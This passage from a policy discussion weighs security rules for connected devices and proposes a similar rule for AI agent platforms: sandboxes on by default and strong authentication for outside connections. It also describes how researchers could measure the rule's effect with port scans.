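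Their effect on attacks is harder to measure, because old devices stay in use for years and an attacker in one country can use hijacked devices from another. A manufacturer can also obey the rule without making its product much safer, for example by accepting a single-letter password, as OpenClaw once did.

A similar rule for agents could require platforms to turn the sandbox on by default and refuse outside connections that lack strong authentication. Researchers could evaluate the second requirement from outside by running the same port scans before and after it took effect and comparing installations made under the old and new rules. They would need the platforms' cooperation to learn how many owners turned the sandbox off.
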